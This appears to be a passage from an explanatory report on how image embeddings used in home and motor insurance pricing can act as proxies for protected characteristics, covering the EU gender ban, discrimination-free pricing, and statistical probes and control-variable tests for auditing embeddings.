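A photograph adds new information to the pricing model. An insurer can also compute an embedding from rating variables it already uses, as in the motor insurance model that described those variables in words. Such an embedding cannot add information about the protected characteristic D, but Blier-Wong points out that it can make a proxy relationship easier for a limited pricing model to use.

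A GLM is limited in this sense because it adds up separate contributions from its inputs. Suppose an insurer knows whether each house is old or new and brick or wood, and the four combinations are equally common. Group A owns 80% of the old brick houses and 80% of the new wooden ones, but 20% of each of the other two kinds. As in world one, group A's houses cost $200 and group B's cost $100.

Old, new, brick and wooden houses then each cost $150 on average. A GLM with one weight for age and one for material therefore gives everyone a price of $150. Age and material together predict the group fairly well, but this GLM cannot use them in combination.

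Now suppose an encoder turns age and material into a number that is 1 for old brick and new wooden houses and 0 for the others. The number gives the insurer no new information about any house. But the GLM can put a weight on it, so the inference about the group now affects the price, which will be $180 when the number is 1 and $120 when it is 0.

An actuary could get the same result without an encoder by adding an interaction, an input that depends on a combination of two others. But the actuary chooses the interaction and can see it in the list of inputs. An embedding may contain many such combinations in unnamed numbers, so even if it uses only approved variables, the model may still use them as a proxy.

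### The European ban on pricing by gender

The EU has tried leaving sex out of insurance pricing. A 2004 directive barred insurers from letting sex affect an individual's premiums or benefits, but allowed member states to make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exception would become invalid after a transitional period, because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. From December 21, 2012, insurers had to offer men and women the same prices in new contracts.

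The ruling left open whether insurers could use factors that correlate with gender. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow them if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not base the price on the driver's height or weight, which correlate with gender but are not comparable risk factors for driving.

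The engine rule makes sense, but it covers which factors an insurer may use, not how much weight each may have. A powerful engine can cause more accidents and also suggest that the driver is a man. If men have more accidents for other reasons, a model without gender will add part of that cost to the engine surcharge. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, read the guidelines as allowing such factors even when they produce indirect discrimination.

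The guidelines also let insurers keep records of gender to assess risk internally and calculate total costs, provided this does not lead to different prices for individuals. A European car insurer could therefore have the gender data needed to calculate a discrimination-free price, while an American home insurer would usually lack the equivalent data on race.

In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) estimated what would happen if a German insurer stopped using gender to set prices. They used about 36,000 car liability policies from 2011, before gender-based pricing was banned. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women with the same recorded characteristics. Men and women in their early forties paid almost the same, and women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more than comparable men.

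The researchers modelled the insurer's premiums without gender and compared the results with a benchmark. For the benchmark, they kept gender in the model and then averaged over it, following a method the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. Lindholm and colleagues describe that method as essentially the same as their own.

The two sets of prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. At ages 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's averaged 59, a larger gap than at most other ages. A small engine was therefore a fairly good sign that a young driver was a woman, so using engine power to set the new price could preserve part of women's old discount. Aseervatham and colleagues add that an insurer could easily strengthen such effects with interactions between variables it already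 uses, much like the combination of age and material in the example above.

Their benchmark is looser than the discrimination-free price in one respect. They averaged using the proportions of men and women in each age group, whereas Lindholm and colleagues require the same weights for everyone. According to the paper, women held about 62% of the policies at ages 21 to 25 but only 35% overall. When the weights vary by age, a customer's age can still act as a proxy for gender in the price. Using the same weights for everyone might therefore give noticeably different results for young drivers.

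Their method also relied on premiums that openly depended on gender, so it would not work on premiums set after the ban. Colorado's draft test would miss the window bars for the same reason.

After the ban took effect, the British price-comparison company Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers and found that the gap between men's and women's premiums had narrowed from 14% to 2%. Women's average premiums had risen by 8% and men's had fallen by 6%. For women aged 17 and 18, premiums had risen by 50%.

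Figures from a longer period are much less striking. Newcastle University (2016) cites a GoCompare analysis of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013, in which premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. A general fall in prices may have offset most of the ban's effect on young women. The comparison sites also had different customers, and the gap between men's and women's premiums before the ban varied greatly by age. According to MoneySupermarket figures in Claims Journal (2012), men aged 17 to 19 had been paying 63% more than women, compared with 10% for people over 65.

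The British government had forecast that the ban on using gender in insurance pricing would raise prices by up to 25% for young women and lower them by 10% for men. When it reviewed the ban six years later, it could not establish whether this had happened. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies Post Implementation Review* (2019) concluded from interviews that insurers were very unlikely to be using gender, but that data on the ban's effects were scarce. Insurers had found other ways to measure risk, including telematics devices, which record how a person drives. The review therefore considered that the prices men and women paid could not show whether the ban had worked.

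*Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, by the consumer group Which?, reports that men in Britain still typically pay more for car insurance, and quotes a comparison site's explanation that men tend to be riskier customers. The remaining gap may simply reflect differences in mileage, engines and past claims. But the prices attached to those factors may also include a surcharge for probably being a man, in which case leaving gender out has not fully removed its effect. Such surcharges could exist even if there were no gap, because they can cancel out. Claims data sorted by gender and by the other factors would be far more informative than another survey of quotes.

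The European experience provides little direct evidence about home insurance. Insurers rarely used sex to price it even before the ban, according to a survey attached to the Commission's guidelines. The numbers in an embedding would also be harder to defend as true risk factors than engine power.

### Objections to the discrimination-free price

Despite its name, the formula does not remove all price differences between groups. In world two, group A still pays $168 on average and group B pays $132, because group A owns more flat-roofed houses. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which D adds nothing to the predicted cost, so the unaware price is already free of proxy discrimination. That price still fails three popular tests of fairness between groups. The simplest, statistical parity, requires prices to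 have the same distribution in every group.

Lindholm and colleagues argue that such tests would make the legality of a factor depend on each company's customers. An insurer whose flat-roofed customers mostly belonged to group A could not charge more for flat roofs, while a competitor with a different mix of customers could. This is a good objection to using statistical parity as the only rule, but it does not answer critics who care about why one group has worse roofs. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not try to correct historical or current injustices.

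Other definitions of fairness can favour using the characteristic. Denuit and colleagues favour a rule under which customers who pay the same premium have the same average claims, whichever group they belong to. The discrimination-free price fails this test in world one, where everyone pays $150 but average claims are $200 for group A and $100 for group B. To pass, the insurer would have to charge by group. Denuit and colleagues recognise that their rule generally conflicts with a ban on the characteristic, and propose it for sensitive factors that insurers may lawfully use.

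The formula can also produce the wrong total. In the smoking example, discrimination-free prices cover 110.77 claims, but there were 112. The shortfall is larger in the example where group A costs $190 with a flat roof and $80 with a pitched one, and group B costs $140 and $130. The discrimination-free prices are $165 and $105, which average $135 per house, while claims average $150.

To restore the total, an insurer can add the same amount to every price or raise all prices by the same percentage. Sometimes it can change P* instead. In the smoking example, raising women's weight from 44.8% to 48.3% restores the total. No choice of P* would help with the roofs, because each group's costs average $135 across the two kinds of roof, so the insurer would have to raise the prices afterwards.

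The freedom to choose P* is a weakness of the formula. In world one, a 50% weight on each group gives everyone a price of $150, and a 90% weight on group A gives $190. Neither price involves an inference about the customer, but only the first matches the insurer's costs. A regulator that adopted the formula would need to specify the weights or require total premiums to match expected claims.

An insurer that charged everyone $150 in world one could also lose owners of pitched roofs to a competitor offering the unaware price of $120. It would be left with the flat-roofed houses, which cost $180 on average. Because of this competition, Aseervatham and colleagues expected insurers simply to drop gender, which predicts costs more accurately than averaging over it. A rule that applied to every insurer would reduce the problem, though customers could still respond by buying more or less cover.

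*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes instead adjusting the probabilities behind a price to limit its sensitivity to the protected characteristic. In an example with men and women, the resulting price rises with the customer's riskiness until it exceeds the best-estimate price for men, the higher-risk group. This penalises risky behaviour more strongly, but an insurer might struggle to explain to a customer why the price is higher than the expected cost for either sex.

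Rare combinations of group and x are a more basic problem for image-based pricing, because the insurer needs an expected cost for every group at every value of x to calculate a discrimination-free price. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a rating variable that records whether a customer attended a girls' college. No men have that value, so the insurer has no claims from which to estimate their cost. It can drop the variable, or it can assume that gender has the same proportional effect at every kind of college, but nobody can check the resulting estimate.

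The same thing would happen in the roof example if group A owned every flat-roofed house and group B owned all the others. Flat-roofed houses might cost more because of the roof or because of the group, and the insurer could not tell which, even with complete records of roof, group and claims. The closer a feature comes to being a perfect proxy, the less evidence there is for correcting its weight. An embedding makes missing combinations of group and features more likely, because few houses share the same 32 numbers and some regions of a city may contain hardly anyone from one group. The insurer then has to rely on its model to estimate costs for those combinations.

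The insurer needs the protected characteristic in its data to fit the best-estimate model, although it does not need to know a new customer's group to quote a price. Customers may find it strange and intrusive if an insurer asks about their religion or sexual orientation so that it can avoid using that information, and some may not answer truthfully. Lindholm and colleagues add that collecting such data could face legal challenges. Their later method, described in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), still needs the characteristic for some customers, but not all.

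## Testing whether an embedding reveals a protected characteristic

A pricing model can use information about race without receiving race as an input, but to show this, an auditor has to know the race of at least some residents. If an insurer says it does not collect race in its pricing data, the auditor may still be able to get this protected characteristic, D, for enough houses from another source.

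An auditor can use a probe, which predicts D from the embedding Z. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes an attacker using the same tool. The attacker needs a way to run images through the encoder and a set of images with known values of D, which can come from a different dataset. An auditor needs nothing more, so an outsider could test a vendor's encoder without seeing an insurer's claims, customer list or pricing formula. But Blier-Wong points out that if D is unknown for every house, nobody can directly measure how accurately an embedding predicts it. The auditor then has to use estimated labels.

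If a probe predicts the protected characteristic D from the embedding better than a stated baseline does, D is recoverable. A separate test is needed to determine whether the price uses that information. In the earlier flat-roof example, a probe did equally well whether or not the surcharge depended on the owner's group.

### Running a probe

The audit has five steps:

1. **Freeze the encoder.** The auditor records its version and turns each photograph into an embedding.
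2. **Attach labels.** These may be residents' own answers to a survey or, more often, census figures for the area around each house.
3. **Set aside whole areas.** The auditor trains the probes on houses in some districts and tests them on houses in others.
4. **Train several probes.** At least one should be linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs as a simple GLM does. At least one should be able to use combinations of inputs, as decision trees and neural networks can.
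5. **Score the predictions.** The auditor compares each score with what a simpler source of information achieves.

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. A probe that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of households belong to group B, a probe that always answers "B" is right 90% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5.

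For a percentage, such as the share of an area's residents who belong to a minority, auditors can use explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² ÷ Σ(d − d̄)²

Here d is the true share in a test area, d̂ is the probe's prediction and d̄ is the average of the true shares. Suppose the true shares in three areas are 10%, 40% and 70%, and the probe predicts 20%, 40% and 60%. The squared errors add up to 200, compared with 1,800 from guessing the average, 40%, every time, so R² is 0.89. R² is zero if the probe does only as well as guessing the average, and negative if it does worse.

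Setting aside whole areas for testing matters because photographs of neighbouring houses show the same trees and weather, and sometimes each other's walls. Suppose 90% of the households on a street belong to group A, and half of its houses are in the training data. A probe can learn to recognise the street and predict "A" for the other half, without learning anything about how group A's houses look elsewhere.

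*Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that predicted facts about buildings from street photographs. Only four tested their models on areas not used for training, and none compared its results with a prediction from location or neighbouring buildings alone.

Recognising a street can still cause harm in insurance, because an insurer usually prices houses in the same districts that supplied its claims data, so its pricing model could also rely on recognising places. It would be sensible to report results from both a random split of houses and a split by area. The random split includes whatever the probe gains by recognising places, while the split by area measures how well it predicts the characteristic in districts it was not trained on.

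### Why the rating variables belong in the test

A pricing model receives the rating variables X as well as the embedding. Blier-Wong therefore recommends predicting the characteristic three times: from X, from Z, and from X and Z together. These invented AUCs illustrate what the comparison can reveal:

| X alone | Z alone | X with Z | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | The embedding repeats what territory and the other rating variables already reveal |
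| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Most of the information comes from the photograph |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | The photograph separates households that look alike in the insurer's records |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Neither source helps until a probe combines them |

Two coin flips can produce the last row. Let X and Z be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let D be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

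| X | Z | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If Z is 0, D is 1 only when X is 1, which happens half the time. If Z is 1, D is 1 only when X is 0, which also happens half the time. Z alone therefore gives no information about D, and the same is true of X. Together they determine it exactly:

D = X + Z − 2XZ

In a city like this, X might record whether a house is in the north or the south, and Z whether the photograph shows brick or wood. Group A lives in the wooden houses of the north and the brick houses of the south, and group B lives in the rest. An auditor who tested Z alone would find no link between it and group membership, but an insurer that also knew X could work out every household's group.

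Even with both inputs, a linear probe would fail because it can only calculate a weighted sum, aX + bZ. If a and b have the same sign, both of group A's scores fall between group B's two scores. If the signs differ, one of group A's scores is above both of group B's and the other is below both. The AUC is 0.5 in either case. The probe needs the product XZ as an input, or a method that can find the interaction, such as a decision tree. A simple GLM could not use this pattern either, but a more flexible pricing model could, so the probes should be at least as flexible as any model the insurer might use.

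In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use the exclusive-or to make a similar point and add a real example from embeddings of chest X-rays, with the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive fact. Doctors often insert a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After the researchers altered the embeddings to hide the tube, their attack on the embeddings alone reached only 0.804. The altered embeddings still revealed something about the tube that the diagnosis did not, which a comparison of those two numbers could miss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe given both the embedding and the diagnosis distinguished those with a tube from those without with an AUC of 0.771, whereas the diagnosis alone would score 0.5.

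The equivalent test for home insurance compares households with the same territory and other recorded facts. If a probe can still separate the groups, the photograph adds information about the protected characteristic beyond those facts.

### Race and income in recent image embeddings

The strongest recent evidence on race comes from satellite images. In *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six ready-made encoders on 82,646 census tracts, which average about 4,000 residents. They summarised the embeddings of all the small squares of land in each tract. From these summaries, they trained a model built from decision trees to predict census figures, and tested it on ten states left out of training.

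| Census figure for the tract | R², weakest encoder | R², strongest encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Households that rent | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Residents in a racial or ethnic minority | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Median family income | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Poverty rate | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Residents with limited English | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Residents with a disability | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Minority share was among the figures the embeddings predicted best, ahead of income and poverty. They left more than half of its variation unexplained, so they could not reliably reveal a tract's racial make-up. But the probe was trained without any tracts from the test states, so its predictions are unlikely to have relied simply on memorised neighbourhoods.

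The researchers also gave the model each tract's land and water area, so the scores do not come from the embeddings alone. Small tracts are mostly urban, and where cities have larger minority populations than the countryside, land area would help predict minority share. An insurance auditor would want a separate score for a model given only the areas or, better, only the insurer's own rating variables.

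Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, predicted the median household income of census block groups, which are smaller than tracts, in six American metropolitan areas. They used three of the same families of encoders. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth reached an R² of 0.44, Prithvi 0.31 and Clay 0.21. Race was not among their 14 indicators.

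Hendrix and colleagues found the opposite order for family income: 0.29 for Clay, 0.23 for the larger of two versions of Prithvi and 0.22 for AlphaEarth. The studies differ in several ways, including the areas they cover and how they split the data. Gong and colleagues divided block groups at random, so a test area could be next to a training area. AlphaEarth's embeddings may be especially good for recognising places near the probe's training areas, although neither study tested this. If they are, an auditor's ranking of the encoders could depend on how the test data were set aside.

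The results also vary by city. When Gong and colleagues trained and tested AlphaEarth probes within a single metropolitan area, R² for income was 0.66 in Seattle and 0.63 in Atlanta, compared with 0.44 for all six areas together. If an insurer sells mainly in one city, its embeddings could therefore reveal more than a national test suggests. Segregation may explain some of the variation for race. *Demographics-Informed Neural Network for Multi-Modal Spatiotemporal forecasting of Urban Growth* (2025) suggests that segregated neighbourhoods with clear boundaries should be easier to identify from above.

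A short embedding can still reveal a protected characteristic. AlphaEarth describes each square of land with 64 numbers, while the Clay and Prithvi embeddings that Gong and colleagues used are at least twelve times as long. AlphaEarth still revealed more about income in their study. The Quebec City embeddings are even shorter than AlphaEarth's, but only a probe could show whether they are short enough to prevent this.

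The evidence from street photographs is less clear. Tan tested three general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on ten street photographs from each of 120 census tracts in New York and Chicago. The models estimated local house prices on a scale from 0 to 9.9, with average errors of 2.1 to 3.0 points. Using the median score of the five nearest tracts as the estimate gave an error of about 0.2 points.

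Most of that gap comes from the data. The price figures cover whole ZIP codes, so 68% of the tracts had exactly the same price as at least one of their five nearest neighbours. For population, whose labels do not have this flaw, the models' errors were 2.0 to 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the neighbours' median. When Tan swapped in photographs from another city but left the original city's name in the question, two of the three models estimated population about as accurately as before, so they had apparently relied on the name. These were small, inexpensive models with no training for the task, so their errors do not set a limit on what a probe could find. But a location baseline would have revealed the problem in any of these tests.

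Income predictions for individual households are rarer. *Predicting Household Water Consumption Using Satellite and Street View Images* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.91 and an accuracy of 72% for household income in two Indian cities. That accuracy is close to the 75% to 78% that models based on a household survey achieved. The inputs included population density, night-time lights and building size as well as the images, so the results cannot be attributed to the images alone. The combined score is still relevant because an insurer would also have some of this information.

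Insurers may have good reasons to buy such embeddings. Google's *Earth AI* (2025) uses AlphaEarth embeddings and a second set that describes the population of each postal code to predict federal risk scores for natural hazards. The same inputs also predict local health statistics, so an insurer that wanted the embeddings only to assess hazards would also receive information about health.

None of these studies tested an encoder that an insurer is known to use for pricing. They make it plausible that a house-price or claims model built on such embeddings could infer race or income, but an insurer would still have to run the test on its own encoder, customers and rating variables.

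### Neighbourhood labels and individual households

Most of these results describe areas. Hendrix and colleagues warn against applying theirs directly to individuals, and a simple example illustrates why.

Suppose a city has two equally large districts. Group A makes up 60% of one and 40% of the other, and the embedding reveals only which district a house is in. A probe can predict each district's share exactly, so its R² is 1. For individual households, its best prediction is "A" in the first district and "not A" in the second, which is right 60% of the time and gives an AUC of 0.6. If the shares were 80% and 20%, R² would still be 1, but the household AUC would be 0.8. A high R² for areas can therefore accompany weak or strong predictions for households, depending on how segregated the city is.

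Area labels can also hide what an embedding reveals about individual households. If some households display a religious symbol by the front door, an embedding that records it could distinguish next-door neighbours by religion. When both houses are labelled with the same district average, a probe cannot be trained to detect that difference, and the auditor cannot measure it without asking the residents their religion.

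The number of houses can make such a test look larger than it is. If an auditor has 10,000 photographs from 50 tracts and labels each house with its tract's minority share, there are only 50 different labels. Adding more photographs from the same tracts helps the probe recognise those tracts but provides little new evidence about how appearance relates to race.

A neighbourhood-level result can still matter for insurance. Redlining targeted neighbourhoods, and a price that rises with a neighbourhood's minority share can harm residents of any race. The auditor should describe the result as a finding about neighbourhoods.

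### Earlier experiments with cars, faces and X-rays

The idea that images reveal more than their users intended predates these encoders. In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) examined the question of race, which the earlier study of Street View cars had left open. They worked on the same scale, finding 22 million cars and sorting them into 2,657 types. They trained a simple model to predict census figures from the mix of cars, using areas in counties whose names begin with A, B or C, and tested it on the rest of the country.

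Across the 165 test cities, the correlation between predicted and actual figures was 0.82 for median household income, 0.81 for the share of Black residents and 0.87 for the share of Asian residents. Predictions could be less accurate for smaller areas, as in Seattle's ZIP codes, where the correlation for the share of Black residents was 0.58. These figures are not directly comparable with the R² values from satellite embeddings, because a correlation can be high even when predictions are consistently too high or too low, and city averages are smoother than tract averages. Although the study used counts of named car types rather than an embedding, it is relevant to the Quebec City photographs because cars apparently remained visible in them.

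Song and Shmatikov showed that an encoder can learn a characteristic unrelated to its task. They trained a model to tell men from women in about 23,000 face photographs in which gender and race were almost unrelated. A probe then predicted race from the model's final embedding with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the largest racial group. When the researchers trained the gender model on faces of only one race, the probe still reached 61% to 62% accuracy on faces of four races.

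Another of their experiments is closer to the case of house photographs. They trained a model only to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. A probe using the model's internal numbers then correctly identified which of 365 kinds of place was shown in 31% of pictures, compared with about 1% for guessing. An encoder trained to predict a building's age and value could plausibly retain unrelated details too.

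In medicine, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. On images from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Models that used age, sex, disease and body build instead of images reached only about 0.65. Predictions from chest X-rays remained better than chance even when the researchers shrank the images to four pixels by four, and predictions from one ninth of an image were usually almost as good as those from the whole. The researchers trained whole models to recognise race, so their scores reflect the information about race in the images. A frozen encoder built for another purpose might keep less of that information.

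Results vary by type of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well to another institution. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Such a shortcut casts doubt on whether a medical image itself contains information about race, but in insurance it is often the proxy that an auditor is looking for. A shortcut that works in only one portfolio, such as a difference in camera quality between districts, could disappear when the photographs are updated.

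### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe predicts D in new areas better than the baseline, the embedding contains information about D that somebody can extract. If every probe fails, the embedding may still contain that information, because the auditor knows only that those probes did not find it with that amount of data.

The same imbalance appears in the mathematics. Suppose two groups are equally large and a probe identifies the right group with probability a. The embedding must then contain at least

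1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about the group, where one bit would identify it exactly. If a is 0.75, the minimum is 0.19 bits. If a is 0.5, the minimum is zero, which is true of every embedding and so reveals nothing. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face-recognition embeddings, makes this point and reports the score of whichever probe does best. A nearest-neighbour probe, which looks for similar faces with known labels, was strongest for gender, and a neural network was strongest for ethnicity. An auditor who tried only one of them would have underestimated one of the two risks.

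No audit can try every probe. An encrypted copy of D contains all the information in D, but a probe without the key will do no better than chance. For this reason researchers distinguish information in general from usable information, which depends on the kind of model trying to extract it. One way to define it for a chosen family of probes is

usable information = L(without Z) − L(with Z)

where L is the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that any probe in the family can achieve. In the coin example, with X available throughout, Z gives a linear probe zero usable bits and a decision tree one bit. Processing data can also add usable information, as the earlier embedding of a house's age and material did for a GLM.

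The family of probes to test depends on what the auditor wants to know. A linear probe gives some indication of what a simple GLM could extract, but much less of what a pricing model built from trees, or next year's model, might extract. He and colleagues altered embeddings of face photographs so that linear probes would fail. On new photographs, the linear probes scored between 0.54 and 0.55 on average, but neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the same embeddings.

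Even well-chosen probes can miss a signal when the sample is small. With 100 households from each group, a probe that does no better than chance will have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. With 1,000 from each group, the range shrinks to about 0.475 to 0.525. Both ranges assume that households are independent, which neighbours are not, so the true ranges are wider. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study of 1,296 patients that retrained only the last layers of an existing model and got an AUC of 0.66 for race, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.79. They suspected a problem with the labels. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on that result alone would have greatly underestimated how much an X-ray can reveal about race.

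With too little training data, a probe can miss a relationship between the embedding and the protected characteristic. If an embedding has 768 numbers and the auditor has labels for only 500 houses, a linear probe can usually match any set of labels on those houses, even random ones. A high score on those houses is therefore not evidence that the embedding reveals the characteristic. The probe may also do badly on new houses because it has learned chance patterns in the sample. More labels, or stronger limits on the probe's weights, might uncover a relationship that the first probe missed.

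An auditor can check for false successes by shuffling the labels, which removes any real link with the embedding, and repeating the whole procedure. He et al. used this method to set a threshold for what counted as a finding. The threshold was an AUC of 0.523 for the face photographs and 0.578 for the chest X-rays, where some groups were very small. An AUC of 0.55 would therefore have counted as a finding only for the photographs.

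A control task tests whether a probe has memorised its examples. For house photographs, an auditor could flip a coin for each neighbourhood, label every house there with the result, and train the same probe to predict the label. The label has no connection with how the houses look, so the probe can do well on other houses in the same neighbourhoods only by recognising the neighbourhood. If it scores 0.85 on the coin flips and 0.87 on race, most of its success with race could come from recognising places. In neighbourhoods outside the training data, its score on the coin flips should fall to about 0.5. If its score for race stays well above 0.5 there, that is much better evidence that the link between the embedding and race extends beyond the training neighbourhoods.

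## Testing whether the price uses what the embedding reveals

A successful probe shows that an embedding contains information about the protected characteristic, D. The pricing model's weights determine whether that information affects a price, and the probe does not use those weights.

Suppose two numbers in an embedding can each be 0 or 1, and a GLM for claim cost gives them very different weights:

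| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Share of houses with a 1, group A / group B | 90% / 10% | 55% / 45% |
| AUC of a probe for the group | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Weight in the GLM | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Increase in group A's average price relative to group B's | 0.8% | 5.0% |

The first number identifies the group well but hardly changes the price, and would not change it at all if its weight were zero. The second predicts the group barely better than chance, yet it produces a price gap about six times as large. An auditor who ranked the numbers by AUC would investigate the wrong one. However, the 5% gap does not prove that the second number is a proxy, since that number might record worn roofs.

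### Evidence from chest X-rays

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this distinction in medicine. It re-examined a finding by Gichoya and colleagues, who had frozen a model trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal numbers. The new layer could predict race even though race and disease were poorly correlated, which raised the concern that the model was using race in its diagnoses.

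Glocker and colleagues objected that the new layer learns its own weights, so its success is not evidence about the weights that produce the diagnosis. In their example of coloured shapes, a model may use one combination of two features to separate blue from orange, while a different combination of the same features separates crosses from circles. A probe for shape will then work on the colour model's features, although shape does not help predict colour. If the same combination separates both colours and shapes, the two kinds of information cannot be disentangled, and a model that uses one may also be using the other.

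The researchers studied about 310,000 X-rays from two public collections. In one collection, 27% of White patients' scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. When the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and how common each disease was, the differences between groups in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that a probe alone cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds, and recommended combining resampling with a model trained on several tasks at once and direct inspection of its features.

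Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how removing information about a patient attribute affects classification. They took embeddings of 230,697 X-rays from six ready-made encoders and subtracted the part that a linear regression on the attribute could predict. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how much its AUC fell.

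| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to recover but mattered most. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in these falls, while recoverability predicted them much less well. For an insurer, this suggests looking first at characteristics whose groups have different claim costs, even if a probe predicts other characteristics better.

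Despite the small figure for race, the price could still depend on information about race in the embeddings. The subtraction was linear, and a neural network could still recover race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear method and got the same ranking, with a small remaining effect for sex and race. Their measure is also based on accuracy, so it could miss a shift in charges from one group of customers to another that leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

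Researchers disagree about how the recoverability of a protected characteristic relates to unequal performance across groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for several diseases both encode age, race and sex and perform unequally across groups, and it links the two. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also perform less equally. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, one of the two encoders whose predictions depended most on race had the smallest performance gap between racial groups. An insurance auditor should therefore measure separately whether a characteristic can be recovered from the embedding, whether the price uses it, and how outcomes differ between groups.

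### The control-variable test

The simplest test of use for a single feature is to fit a model of claim cost twice, first without D and then with it:

cost = a + bZ + error

cost = a′ + b′Z + cD + error

If the coefficient on Z shrinks when D is added to the model, Z was predicting cost partly by standing in for D. According to Carrier Management, the consumer advocate Birnbaum compared this method with an ordinary actuarial control. He noted that differences between states' legal systems can distort a national pricing model. An insurer can include the state as a control variable to estimate the other effects properly, then leave it out of the deployed model. Birnbaum recommends doing the same with race.

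The earlier example with flat and pitched roofs gives exact numbers. Flat-roofed houses cost $60 more than others in both worlds, so b is 60. In world one, where cost depends only on the group, adding D reduces the coefficient to 0. In world two, where cost depends only on the roof, it stays at 60. The general relationship is

b = b′ + c × [P(A | flat roof) − P(A | pitched roof)]

The difference in brackets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. World one gives 0 + 100 × 0.6 = 60, and world two gives 60 + 0 × 0.6 = 60.

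Real cases are likely to fall in between. In a mixed world, a flat roof might add $30 to the cost and membership of group A might add $50. The coefficient without D is again 30 + 50 × 0.6 = 60, and adding D halves it to 30. The insurer would see the same claims by roof type in all three worlds.

The outcome in this test has to be claim cost, because fitting both models to the insurer's prices, as Colorado's draft test would, can miss a proxy.

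### Testing an embedding as a block

Single coefficients are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated, as the numbers in an embedding usually are. Suppose two of them, z₁ and z₂, are equal for nearly every house, and their coefficients are $40 and $20 in the model without D but $90 and −$30 in the model with D. Each coefficient changes by $50, yet a house where both numbers are 1 is still priced $60 higher than a house where both are 0. Changes too small to attract attention in single coefficients can also add up to a large change in price. If 32 coefficients each fell by $1, some prices could change by $32.

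An auditor can avoid both mistakes by comparing predicted prices:

1. Fit claim cost to X and Z, and calculate the unaware price of each house.
2. Fit claim cost to X, Z and D, and use this second model to calculate the discrimination-free price of each house.
3. Scale both sets of prices to the same total and subtract one from the other, using houses that neither model was fitted to.
4. Repeat the calculation with X alone.

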